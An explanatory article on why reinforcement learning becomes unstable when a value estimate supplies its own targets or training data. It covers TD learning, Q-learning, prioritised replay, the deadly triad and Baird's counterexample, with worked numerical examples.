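# Instability of learning when a learned value estimate selects its own training data

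## What is a value estimate, and how does it come to choose its own training data?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so many methods learn to predict how much reward will follow from the current state. This prediction, called a value estimate, is roughly like a chess player's sense that a position is good long before the game ends.

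A value estimate is unusual to train because the program computes the training targets partly from the estimate itself and also uses the estimate to choose its actions, which determine what data it collects. Either arrangement can cause problems in training. Researchers have known since the 1990s of very small problems on which the estimate grows without limit.

### A robot in a corridor

Murphy (2025) works through an example in *Reinforcement Learning* that is small enough to follow by hand. Here it is recast as a robot in a corridor of three cells, with a stairwell beyond the left-hand cell and a charging station beyond the right-hand one. The robot can move left or right, and an episode (one run of the task) ends when it enters the stairwell or reaches the charger. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

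The value of a move depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, moving right is worth 1 from the right-hand cell, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the left-hand cell. With γ = 0, only the move that reaches the charger has any value, so the values don't help a robot in the other two cells choose a direction. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the reward, so moving left from the middle cell is worth as much as moving right, because the robot can always turn round later.

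A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The value function of a policy gives the average discounted reward that follows a state *s* when the agent acts by that policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same average with the first action fixed at *a*. The world and the policy determine these values, but the agent has only estimates of them, written *V* and *Q* below.

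### Learning an estimate from an estimate

Monte Carlo estimation learns a value by running the policy to the end of the episode, adding up the discounted rewards, and moving the estimate towards the total. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate before the episode ends, using later estimates. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) explains this with a daily forecast of where the stock market will stand at the end of the year. If today's forecast is much lower than yesterday's, yesterday's was probably too high, and the forecaster can correct for that now instead of in December.

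The gap between the two predictions is the TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value estimate for the new state, minus the estimate for the old one. The first two terms form the target. Because the target contains the agent's own current estimate, learning from it is called bootstrapping.

A corridor of three cells needs only a table with one entry per cell. A video game has far too many states for that, so the agent uses function approximation, in which a limited set of parameters θ serves all states at once. In the linear case each state has a list of numerical features φ(*s*), and the estimate is their weighted sum, $V(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The update after each step is

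$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\phi(s_t)$$

where α is a small step size. Each parameter moves in proportion to the TD error and to the strength of its feature in the state the agent has just left. States share parameters, though, so an update meant for one state changes the values of others. One of those others may be the very state that supplied the target.

This is a semi-gradient update, which treats the target as a fixed number even though changing θ also changes the target. A true gradient step on the squared TD error would account for that change. Murphy points out that the rule resembles ordinary gradient descent but is not a gradient step on any objective function. Training is therefore not guaranteed to reduce any single loss, so the usual reason for expecting it to converge does not apply.

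To find a good policy as well as judge a given one, the agent can apply the same idea to action values. Q-learning moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target *y*:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

where *s′* is the next state and *b* runs over the actions available there. The maximum means that the target assumes the best-looking next action, whatever the agent goes on to do. Murphy's robot starts with every estimate at 0 and a step size of 1. In its first episode it wanders, and only the last move, into the charger, has an effect: the estimate for moving right from the right-hand cell becomes 1. In the second episode the middle cell picks up 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third the left-hand cell gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. All three numbers are correct, and the robot reached two of them by copying from its own earlier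 estimates.

Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to give a value that is too high, because the largest estimate is often one whose noise happens to be positive. Murphy gives the example of a state that offers many actions, each with a random reward averaging −0.1, while avoiding the state earns 0. After a few tries, some of the actions have positive estimated values by luck. Q-learning uses the largest of these estimates, so it may steer the agent towards a state it should avoid.

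### Behaviour policy and target policy

An agent that always took the action that looked best would never learn about the others. The policy that generates the data (the behaviour policy μ) therefore usually differs from the policy whose value the agent is learning (the target policy π). Training is on-policy when the data follow the distribution that the target policy would produce, and off-policy otherwise. Q-learning is off-policy because its target policy is greedy, meaning it takes the action with the highest estimate, while its behaviour policy includes some exploration.

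Two simple exploration rules are common. An ε-greedy policy takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. A softmax (Boltzmann) policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/τ). A low temperature τ makes the choice nearly greedy, and a high one makes it nearly uniform.

When an agent evaluates one policy on another's data, it can weight each update by the importance ratio

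$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

If the target policy always goes right and the behaviour policy goes right 95% of the time, the importance-sampling ratio gives steps to the right a weight of about 1.05 and steps to the left a weight of 0. One-step Q-learning doesn't need this ratio because its target already uses the greedy next action. Even where the ratio applies, it corrects only for the choice of action in each state. The data still contains states as often as the behaviour policy visits them, so the stability guarantee for on-policy TD learning does not carry over, as *A Convergent Off-Policy Temporal Difference Algorithm* (2019) explains.

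Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which they draw training examples at random. This lets them use each transition several times and avoids training on long runs of near-identical examples from consecutive steps. The buffer also makes training off-policy, because older versions of the policy generated the stored data.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) combined these parts in the deep Q-network (DQN). This neural network takes the pixels of an Atari game as input and outputs one value estimate per action. It learns by Q-learning on random samples from a buffer of the last million frames, and it acts ε-greedily, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. DQN outperformed all earlier methods on six of the seven games they tried.

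### Three ways in which the estimate selects data

A value estimate affects its own training data most directly through the agent's actions. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose highest-valued action is to move left. Its training samples then come mostly from the left-hand side, and if the maximum switches to the right, so does the training data. This switch can be abrupt. Murphy tabulates an example with two actions and ε = 0.1, in which estimates of 4.90 and 5.10 lead an ε-greedy agent to take the first action 5% of the time. If the estimates change to 5.05 and 4.95, it takes that action 95% of the time, whereas a softmax agent with temperature 1 moves only from 45% to 53%. *Distributed Deep Q-Learning* (2015) lists this sensitivity among the causes of instability in reinforcement learning with neural networks, since a small update to *Q* can greatly change the policy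 and therefore the data distribution.

Selection can also happen after the data are in the buffer. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced DQN's uniform sampling with a rule that replays a stored transition more often when its TD error is large. The probability of drawing transition *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,\kappa}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\kappa}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + c$$

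where *c* is a small positive constant that keeps every probability above zero, and the exponent κ sets the strength of the effect (κ = 0 gives uniform sampling). The reasoning is that a surprising transition has more to teach. They made the case with a chain of *n* states in which one wrong move ends the episode, so that a random sequence of moves reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Nearly everything in the buffer is then failure, and replaying transitions in a good order speeds up learning exponentially. On Atari, DQN with prioritised replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

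However, the TD error depends on the current estimate and can mislead. The agent recomputes the error only for transitions that it replays. Under a purely greedy version of the rule, if a transition's error was small on the first visit, newer data may push it out of the buffer before it is replayed again. Random rewards produce large errors that the agent can't learn from, and bootstrapping adds errors in the estimate to that noise. Schaul and colleagues also note that prioritised sampling changes the solution to which the estimates converge, even if the policy and the distribution of states stay fixed. They correct for this by scaling down the updates from over-sampled transitions with a weight $(1/(N \cdot P(i)))^\beta$, for a buffer of *N* transitions. They raise β to 1, the full correction, only at the end of training because they hypothesise that a small bias does little harm while everything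 else is still changing.

The remaining route is to rank or filter generated samples. For example, a model makes sixteen attempts at the same mathematics problem, a learned estimate scores them, and training continues on the four with the highest scores. The training set therefore gains samples that the estimate overrates and loses samples that it underrates. When the robot acts on an inflated estimate, it receives the corridor's actual reward, and the shortfall becomes part of its training data. A filter that relies on scores alone gets no such outside result unless someone adds a check.

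### Two loops, and how they fail

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists "the data distribution changes" and "the target changes" as separate reasons why neural networks are hard to combine with reinforcement learning. These correspond to two feedback loops. In the first, the value estimate affects which data it is trained on, through actions, replay priorities or filters. In the second, the estimate is used to compute its own targets, so each parameter update also changes the targets for the next one. Most practical systems contain both loops, but a learner can have either without the other.

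| Learner | Estimate supplies its own targets | Estimate supplies its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation of a fixed policy | no | no |
| TD learning on data from a fixed policy | yes | no |
| Monte Carlo returns with greedy or ε-greedy actions | no | yes |
| Q-learning with ε-greedy actions | yes | yes |

The feedback loop through the data is easy to confuse with divergence caused by the approximator and the targets. After their left-and-right example, Mnih and colleagues remark that the resulting feedback loops could leave the parameters stuck in a poor local minimum, or even make them "diverge catastrophically". The example makes getting stuck plausible. For divergence, they cite a work they cited earlier to show that Q-learning can diverge with a nonlinear function approximator. That result concerns the approximator and the targets, and does not depend on the agent choosing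 its data. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the loop through the data more mildly, as a game that gets stuck making moves in one area.

Three failures need to be distinguished: divergence, oscillation and settling on a wrong answer. Divergence is growth of the parameters or value estimates without bound. Oscillation is endless movement back and forth. For example, while the robot goes left, its shared parameters adjust to left-hand data until going right looks better, and then the reverse happens. Settling on a wrong answer is harder to detect. Suppose the stairwell gives a reward of 0.2, and a purely greedy robot, starting in the left-hand cell, happens to step into it on its first move. Its estimate for going left becomes 0.2, its estimate for going right stays at 0, and it takes the stairs from then on, even though going right is worth 0.81. The robot never sees a transition that contradicts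 its estimates, and its TD error on the data it does collect is exactly zero. None of these failures by itself amounts to runaway optimisation, a loop that pushes behaviour ever harder towards what the estimate favours, whatever the true outcome.

A value estimate can diverge even when it does not select its own training data. Sutton and colleagues describe two states that share one parameter, with estimated values θ and 2θ, and a transition from the first to the second with zero reward. Suppose θ starts at 10, the discount factor is near 1, the step size is 0.1, and training repeats that transition alone. The target is about 20, so θ rises to about 11. The target is then about 22, so θ rises to about 12.1. Although the data stay the same, θ grows without bound because each update also raises the target. Baird's 1995 counterexample, the best-known case of this kind, also diverges under a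 fixed behaviour policy. Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, which together are known as the deadly triad.

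## Why can off-policy training with function approximation diverge?

The example of two states that share one parameter is small enough to solve completely, and it illustrates most of the general theory. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published the earliest version in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996), as a warning about using dynamic programming when a few shared parameters represent all the values. Dynamic programming computes values by repeated sweeps through the states of a known problem.

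### Two states and one parameter

Two states share a single parameter, *w*. State 1 has feature value 1 and estimate *w*, and it always leads to state 2, which has feature value 2 and estimate 2*w*. Every reward is zero, so the true values are zero and *w* = 0 represents them exactly. Any divergence in this example is therefore not caused by a lack of expressive power.

Suppose that training updates only state 1. The TD error and the update are

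$$\delta = 0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w, \qquad w \leftarrow \left[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\right] w$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the bracket equals 1.098. If *w* starts at 10, it exceeds 25 after ten updates and 100,000 after a hundred. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At α = 0.01, *w* takes about 71 updates to double instead of about 7. The growth stops only if γ is one half or less.

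The semi-gradient rule makes this possible because it treats its target as fixed, even though the target changes with *w*. A rule that also differentiated the target would multiply *w* by about 0.904 at each update, and *w* would shrink to zero.

So far the example is only a fragment, because state 2 leads nowhere. Let it lead to itself, again with zero reward. Its TD error is 2γ*w* − 2*w*, and since its feature is 2, an update there changes *w* by −4α(1 − γ)*w*. This correction has the right sign, but it is weak when γ is close to 1, because the target for state 2 is then almost the same as its current value. At γ = 0.99, an update of state 1 adds 0.98α*w* and an update of state 2 removes only 0.04α*w*. If training updates the two states equally often, the change per pair of updates is, for small α,

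$$\alpha\left[(2\gamma - 1) - 4(1-\gamma)\right] w = \alpha\,(6\gamma - 5)\,w$$

so *w* still grows whenever γ exceeds 5/6. To hold *w* steady at γ = 0.99, training needs 0.98/0.04 = 24.5 updates of state 2 for each update of state 1, or 25 in whole numbers. At γ = 0.999 it needs 250. An agent that really followed these transitions would supply them without trying, since it would pass through state 1 once and then stay in state 2 for ever.

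It is tempting to blame the small, noisy steps of TD learning, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's version has no such steps. In each round it computes the target 2γ*w* for both states and then chooses the new parameter *w′* that fits the two targets best, by minimising

$$(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2$$

The solution is *w′* = (6γ/5)*w*, which grows under the same condition, γ > 5/6. At γ = 0.99, every round multiplies *w* by 1.188. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* conclude more generally that the instability does not require sampling, because dynamic programming diverges too. It also does not require exploration or policy improvement, because predicting the value of a fixed policy can diverge, or a complicated network, because a linear approximator is enough.

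### The expected update and its matrix

With many parameters, a matrix takes over the role of the number 6γ − 5. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors φ(*s*), let *P* hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the target policy, and let *D* be a diagonal matrix whose entries *d*(*s*) give the share of updates that each state receives. Averaged over the data, the linear TD update becomes

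$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(b - A\theta), \qquad A = \Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi$$

where *b* is the average of the reward times the feature vector. If θ* is the point at which the update stops, so that *A*θ* = *b*, then the distance from that point evolves as

$$\theta - \theta^* \leftarrow (I - \alpha A)(\theta - \theta^*)$$

Rewards appear only in *b*. They affect where the stopping point is but not whether the parameters converge to it or diverge, so an example can set all rewards to zero without losing generality.

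Sutton and colleagues call an algorithm stable when this averaged update converges to one fixed point from every starting value. For a small enough step size, that happens exactly when all the eigenvalues of *A* have positive real parts. A simpler condition that guarantees it is positive definiteness: *y*ᵀ*Ay* > 0 for every nonzero vector *y*. Geometrically, the average step then always has a component pointing back towards θ*. In the two-state example *A* is a single number,

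$$A = d_1(1 - 2\gamma) + 4\,d_2(1-\gamma)$$

At γ = 0.99, *A* equals −0.98 when training updates only state 1 and −0.47 when it updates both states equally. Because *A* is negative in both cases, the weight grows in magnitude at any positive step size.

In ordinary gradient descent, the corresponding matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss and is always symmetric. The TD matrix generally isn't symmetric, because φ(*s*) and the features of the next state enter it differently. *Off-policy methods with approximation* credits Etienne Barnard with using this observation in 1993 to prove that TD learning does not follow the gradient of any function. Any stability in linear TD learning must therefore come from the relation between *D*, the states that training updates, and *P*, the transitions that the target policy produces.

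### Why on-policy training is stable

When an agent follows one policy for a long time, the share of time it spends in each state usually settles down to a stationary distribution. Its defining property is that one more step leaves it unchanged:

$$\sum_s d(s)\,P(s,s') = d(s')$$

On-policy training updates states in these proportions, and this is enough to prove that *A* is positive definite. Take any nonzero *y*, let *v* = Φ*y* be the corresponding vector of state values, and measure its size by weighting each state by how often it occurs:

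$$\|v\|_d^2 = \sum_s d(s)\,v(s)^2$$

Write (*Pv*)(*s*) for the average value of the state that follows *s*. Multiplying out the definition of *A* and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$y^\top A y = \|v\|_d^2 - \gamma \sum_s d(s)\,v(s)\,(Pv)(s) \;\ge\; \|v\|_d^2 - \gamma\,\|v\|_d\,\|Pv\|_d$$

It remains to show that averaging over next states cannot increase the norm. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

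$$\|Pv\|_d^2 \;\le\; \sum_s d(s) \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,v(s')^2 \;=\; \sum_{s'} d(s')\,v(s')^2 \;=\; \|v\|_d^2$$

Therefore *y*ᵀ*Ay* ≥ (1 − γ)‖*v*‖², which is positive as long as no feature is redundant and the agent visits every state. The proof uses stationarity only at the first equals sign in the last display. Sutton and colleagues prove the same result differently. They show that every column of *D*(*I* − γ*P*) has a positive sum, then use a theorem from 1988 to conclude that the matrix is positive definite.

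Intuitively, when an agent trains on-policy, it must leave any highly valued state it enters, and training updates that state too. The update lowers the state's value unless the agent receives a reward or the next state has an even higher estimate. Estimates cannot keep rising from state to state indefinitely, so eventually the agent receives a reward or the estimates fall.

Whether *w* diverges depends on the transitions as well as on how often each state is updated. Suppose state 2 in the two-state example leads back to state 1 instead of to itself. An agent that follows these transitions alternates between the states and updates them equally often, the same proportions that made *w* grow before. But the target for state 2 is now γ*w* instead of 2γ*w*, so at γ = 0.99 an update there removes 2.02α*w*, more than twice what an update of state 1 adds, and *w* shrinks to zero.

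Stability concerns the averaged update, but a real learner updates from one random transition at a time. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that linear TD learning converges with probability one when it updates its parameters during a single endless trajectory, for both finite and infinite state spaces. They also characterised the limit and bounded its error.

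The same norm inequality yields a simple bound of this kind. The limit satisfies *V* = Π*TV*, where *T* computes the bootstrapped targets (reward plus γ times the average next value) and Π replaces a value function by the nearest one that the features can represent. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) recalls that such a projection never increases distances in the norm that defines it. On-policy, *T* shrinks distances by the factor γ in that same norm, so the error of the limit satisfies

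$$\|V - V_\pi\|_d \;\le\; \gamma\,\|V - V_\pi\|_d + \|\Pi V_\pi - V_\pi\|_d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|V - V_\pi\|_d \;\le\; \frac{\|\Pi V_\pi - V_\pi\|_d}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, this bound allows an error 100 times as large as the smallest the features could achieve. On-policy training prevents the estimate from diverging, but it can still converge to inaccurate values.

### Where the proof breaks

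In off-policy training, the behaviour policy determines the shares *d*(*s*), while *P* still describes the target policy. The sum Σ*d*(*s*)*P*(*s*,*s′*) is then the distribution of states after one step of the target policy, which need not equal the distribution of the data. The equality in the proof is therefore no longer guaranteed, and averaging over next states can increase the norm.

In the two-state example with equal updates, half the weight lies on each state, but one step of the target policy moves all of it to state 2. The values (*w*, 2*w*) have a squared norm of ½*w*² + ½(2*w*)² = 2.5*w*², while the next-state values (2*w*, 2*w*) have a squared norm of 4*w*². The norm therefore grows by 26%, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it by only 1%. The sum in the formula for *y*ᵀ*Ay* equals 3*w*² here, so *A* = 2.5 − 3γ. This is negative exactly when γ > 5/6, which matches the direct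 calculation.

The failure of the convergence proof does not imply divergence. At γ = 0.8, the discount does not fully offset the increase in the norm, but *A* = 0.1 and *w* still converges. Off-policy convergence also depends on the features, whereas the on-policy guarantee holds for every choice of linear features. If state 1 had feature value 2 and state 2 had feature value 1, the estimates would be 2*w* and *w*, updating either state would shrink *w*, and the same off-policy data would not cause divergence.

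Small departures from on-policy data are also safe. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that *D*(*I* − γ*P*) stays positive definite when the behaviour policy's state distribution is close enough to the target policy's. The required closeness depends on the problem. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, state 2 must receive at least about 96% of the updates, so *w* would diverge even on a data set that gave it 90%.

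### Why importance ratios do not repair the state distribution

The importance ratio ρ seems designed for this problem. Averaging a weighted quantity *X* over the actions taken in one state shows how far it reaches:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho X \mid s] = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid s,a] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid s]$$

Within each state, the ratio reproduces exactly what the target policy would have experienced. The average over states lies outside this calculation and still uses the behaviour policy's frequencies. The resulting matrix is

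$$A = \Phi^\top D_\mu\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)\,\Phi$$

with the target policy's transitions in the middle and the behaviour policy's states on the diagonal, which is the very mismatch that broke the proof.

Sutton and colleagues turn the two-state example into a complete problem that shows this. From either state, the action *left* leads to state 1 and *right* leads to state 2. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability one half, so it is in each state half the time. The target policy always goes right. The ratio is therefore 2 for a move to the right and 0 for a move to the left, so moves to the left have no effect on *w*. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and *w* = 10, a move to the right from state 1 raises *w* by 1.6, and one from state 2 lowers it by 0.8. Both happen equally often, so *w* grows. The ratio does not prevent this because it doubles both the increase and the decrease.

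*Off-policy methods with approximation* splits off-policy learning into an easy problem about the future, getting the targets right, and a hard problem about the present, choosing which states to update. In *Advanced Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, Hanna likewise notes that applying an importance-sampling ratio at every step of a multi-step return corrects the return but does not change how the states are weighted.

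In principle, ratios can correct the states too. Multiplying together all the ratios since the start of the data converts the behaviour policy's state distribution into the target policy's, so the on-policy proof applies again. In the left-and-right problem, the product after twenty moves is 2²⁰, or about a million, if every move went right, and 0 otherwise. The chance of twenty moves to the right is about one in a million, so the average weight is 1, but almost every run would stop learning within a few moves, and a very rare one would take huge steps. Sutton and colleagues judge the approach infeasible for tasks that never end. Gradient and emphatic TD methods restore stability less drastically.

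### Removing one part of the deadly triad at a time

In 1995, the year Baird published his counterexample, Sutton described the danger of combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the problem thoroughly in 1997, and Sutton coined the name "deadly triad" in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) cites Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook for the name. Kang's note of June 2026 still lists the triad among the limits of semi-gradient TD learning.

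According to *Off-policy methods with approximation*, any two of the three parts are safe together. The two-state example, with state 2 leading to itself and γ = 0.99, bears this out:

| Training on the two-state example | Result |
|---|---|
| Shared parameter, bootstrapped targets, equal updates | *A* = −0.47, and *w* grows without bound |
| A separate table entry for each state | both entries shrink to 0 |
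| Actual returns as targets | *A* = 2.5, and *w* shrinks to 0 |
| Updates in the target policy's long-run proportions (all in state 2) | *A* = 0.04, and *w* shrinks slowly to 0 |

**Function approximation.** With a table, the entry for state 2 shrinks because its target is 0.99 times itself, and the entry for state 1 falls with it. If training never updates state 2, the estimates can stay wrong, but they remain bounded. If the entry for state 2 stays at 20, the entry for state 1 moves to 19.8 and stops there, because raising one entry no longer raises the other. However, the agent must store and visit every state separately and learns nothing about a state from similar ones, which is unworkable in most problems of practical interest.

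Van Hasselt and colleagues added another learnable parameter *u* to the example, making the value of a state *w*(φ(*s*) + *u*). This approximator is more flexible than a single shared number but less flexible than a table. With the same starting point and the same equal updates, the estimates first grew as if diverging, then fell and converged to zero. A more flexible approximator can therefore sometimes recover, but this one example doesn't show that it generally will.

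Without bootstrapping, the targets are the actual (Monte Carlo) returns, all zero here, so no update can raise its own target. The matrix becomes Φᵀ*D*Φ, which is positive definite for any distribution that covers the states, on-policy or not. Learning is slower, however. The agent must wait for the outcome, store what happened in the meantime and cope with noisier targets, and in a task without an end it never gets a complete return. *Off-policy methods with approximation* shows four experiments in which learning without bootstrapping performs very poorly, although, according to the same paper, bootstrapping introduces a bias that harms the final accuracy.

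An agent can also bootstrap less by adding up the rewards of *n* steps before using its estimate. The factor γ in the matrix then becomes γⁿ. For the example with equal updates, *A* = 2.5 − 3γⁿ, which at γ = 0.99 is positive once *n* reaches 19. But an off-policy return of 19 steps needs 19 ratios. In the left-and-right problem, their product is 524,288 on the rare occasions when it is not zero, so reducing the effect of the bias in the states this way brings back the variance. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that *n*-step targets do not guarantee positive definiteness in general. Target networks, which compute the targets from a delayed copy of the parameters, do not remove bootstrapping either. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that *w* still diverges with a target network, but more slowly.

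**Off-policy training.** Training on-policy instead restores the proof, and many successful agents learn this way. Hanna lists the advantages they give up. An off-policy agent can explore with one policy while learning the value of another, and can learn about many reward signals and target policies from the same experience. It can also reuse old data, as DQN does with its replay buffer. To become on-policy, Q-learning would have to stop exploring or stop learning about the greedy policy.

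The rule that any two parts are safe has exceptions, because the on-policy proof covers only linear approximators and a particular kind of target. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1996), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy accompany their convergence result with two counterexamples, one with updates that don't follow the actual trajectory and one with a nonlinear approximator. A less familiar exception concerns TD(λ), which blends targets ranging from one-step bootstrapping at λ = 0 to full returns at λ = 1. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2017) notes that on-policy training keeps *A* positive definite for any constant λ, but constructs a case where *A* is not positive definite because λ varies from state to state. The data in that case are fully on-policy and the approximator is linear, so the usual guarantee depends on how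 the agent bootstraps as well as on where its data come from.

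## What does Baird's counterexample prove, and what does it leave out?

The approximator in the two-state example can represent the correct values but little else, because it must give state 2 twice the value it gives state 1. A sceptic could therefore blame the divergence on an approximator too crude for real use. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) had already presented a problem that avoids this objection, and it has been the standard test case for off-policy learning since.

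### Seven states and eight weights

The best-known version today comes from the chapter on off-policy methods in Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook. It has six upper states and one lower state. In every state the agent can take a "dashed" action, which leads to each of the six upper states with equal probability, or a "solid" action, which always leads to the lower state. Every reward is zero and the discount factor is 0.99.

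The behaviour policy takes the dashed action with probability 6/7 and the solid one with probability 1/7, so the next state is equally likely to be any of the seven. The target policy always takes the solid action, so an agent that followed it would reach the lower state after one move and stay there.

Eight weights determine the seven estimates:

$$V(s_i) = 2w_i + w_8 \quad (i = 1,\dots,6), \qquad V(s_7) = w_7 + 2w_8$$

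Each state has a weight of its own, and all seven share $w_8$, which counts double in the lower state.

The importance ratio is 7 for the solid action and 0 for the dashed one. Six moves in seven therefore change nothing on average, and the remaining move counts sevenfold. Averaged over the data, this has the same effect as a sweep that updates every state once with equal weight:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{7}\sum_s \delta(s)\,\phi(s), \qquad \delta(s) = 0.99\,V(s_7) - V(s)$$

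### Why each sweep makes the next one worse

Sutton and Barto start from the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 1). The estimated value is then 2 + 1 = 3 for each upper state and 10 + 2 = 12 for the lower state. The target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so the TD error is 8.88 in each upper state and −0.12 in the lower one.

Each of the six upper states adds 8.88 to the update for the shared weight $w_8$, and the lower state subtracts only 2 × 0.12, for a total of 53.04. Averaged over the seven states and multiplied by a step size of 0.01, this raises $w_8$ from 1 to about 1.076. The first six weights rise to about 1.025, and $w_7$ hardly changes.

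These changes raise the upper states' values toward their target, from 3 to 3.127. But the lower state's value includes twice the shared weight, so it rises from 12 to 12.151, which raises the target too. The TD error in the upper states is now 8.903, slightly larger than before.

The reason is easiest to see by counting in units of α/7 times the upper states' TD error. An upper state gains 4 units through its own weight and 6 through the shared one, or 10 in all. The lower state gains 2 × 6 = 12 through the shared weight. Discounting reduces the 12 to 11.88, which still exceeds 10, so the target moves away faster than the estimates approach it. The lower state's own correction is too weak to make up the difference. Continuing the calculation gives:

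| Quantity | Start | 1 sweep | 100 sweeps | 1,000 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of $w_1$ to $w_6$ | 1 | 1.03 | 3.9 | 114 |
| $w_7$ | 10 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 6.85 |
| Shared weight $w_8$ | 1 | 1.08 | 9.6 | 335 |
| Value of each upper state | 3 | 3.13 | 17.4 | 564 |
| Value of the lower state | 12 | 12.15 | 29.2 | 677 |
| TD error in each upper state | 8.88 | 8.90 | 11.5 | 106 |

In the long run the estimates double about every 290 sweeps. All the true values are zero.

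No single update looks like a mistake. If training updated only one upper state, its value would gain 5 units and the lower state's only 2, and its error would shrink. The harm is to the other five upper states, which gain 1 unit each while their shared target gains almost 2. The number of upper states therefore matters. With *n* of them, and equal updates for all states, the estimates grow only if

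$$\gamma > \frac{n+9}{2n+5}$$

The threshold is 15/17, or about 0.88, for six upper states. For four or fewer, it is at least 1, so the estimates converge at every permitted discount factor if the step size is small enough.

### What the example rules out

As in the two-state example, neither noise nor the step size causes the divergence. Sutton and Barto show that the weights diverge both with sampled transitions and with these exact updates. The starting weights make the growth visible early, but the estimates also diverge from almost any other starting point.

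The approximator in Baird's counterexample can represent the correct values, but that doesn't help if the updates move the estimates away from them. With eight weights and seven linearly independent feature vectors, it can represent every possible set of values for the seven states. The correct values are all zero, and infinitely many weight vectors produce them, namely the multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, −2).

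That leaves the features and the distribution of updates. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the features as designed to cause unnecessary generalisation, which leads to divergence when the two policies also differ greatly. Changing only the distribution can restore stability. At γ = 0.99 the weights converge if the lower state receives more than about 86% of the updates, rather than the 14% it receives under the behaviour policy, and the rest are spread evenly over the upper states.

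Baird's counterexample proves that semi-gradient TD learning is not guaranteed to converge with arbitrary linear features and arbitrary data. It does not show how often learning diverges with ordinary features, and its own features are clearly not ordinary.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, report a more general result. Given a policy's long-run state distribution and any other distribution, however similar, there is some Markov chain (a set of states with fixed transition probabilities) with the first as its long-run distribution, and some set of linear features, for which TD learning diverges when it samples states from the second. This is consistent with the finding that small departures from on-policy data are safe, because each problem and set of features has some harmless margin of mismatch, but no fixed margin is harmless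 for all problems.

### Several problems under one name

The name "Baird's counterexample" does not refer to the same problem in every paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a star of six states and contrasts it with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned on-policy. With five upper states and the same pattern of features as the textbook version, the discount factor γ above which learning diverges rises to 14/15, or about 0.93. Setting γ = 0.9 would therefore cause divergence in the textbook version but not in the six-state one.

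Baird's counterexample also has a version for Q-learning, in which the approximator estimates the value of each action in each state. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) uses a version with six states, two actions and 12 parameters, one for each state–action pair. The dotted action leads to one of the first five states at random, and the solid action leads to the sixth. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.8, at which every algorithm tested converges. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, credit Baird with a version that has seven states, 14 features and equal probabilities for the two actions. They also show that a target network alone does not guarantee stability.

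The Q-learning version matters because it is closer to the case of an agent that improves its policy. The target policy is fixed in the textbook version, but in Q-learning it is greedy with respect to the value estimates, so the estimates determine both the target policy and the update targets. They still don't determine the data, because the behaviour policy doesn't depend on them.

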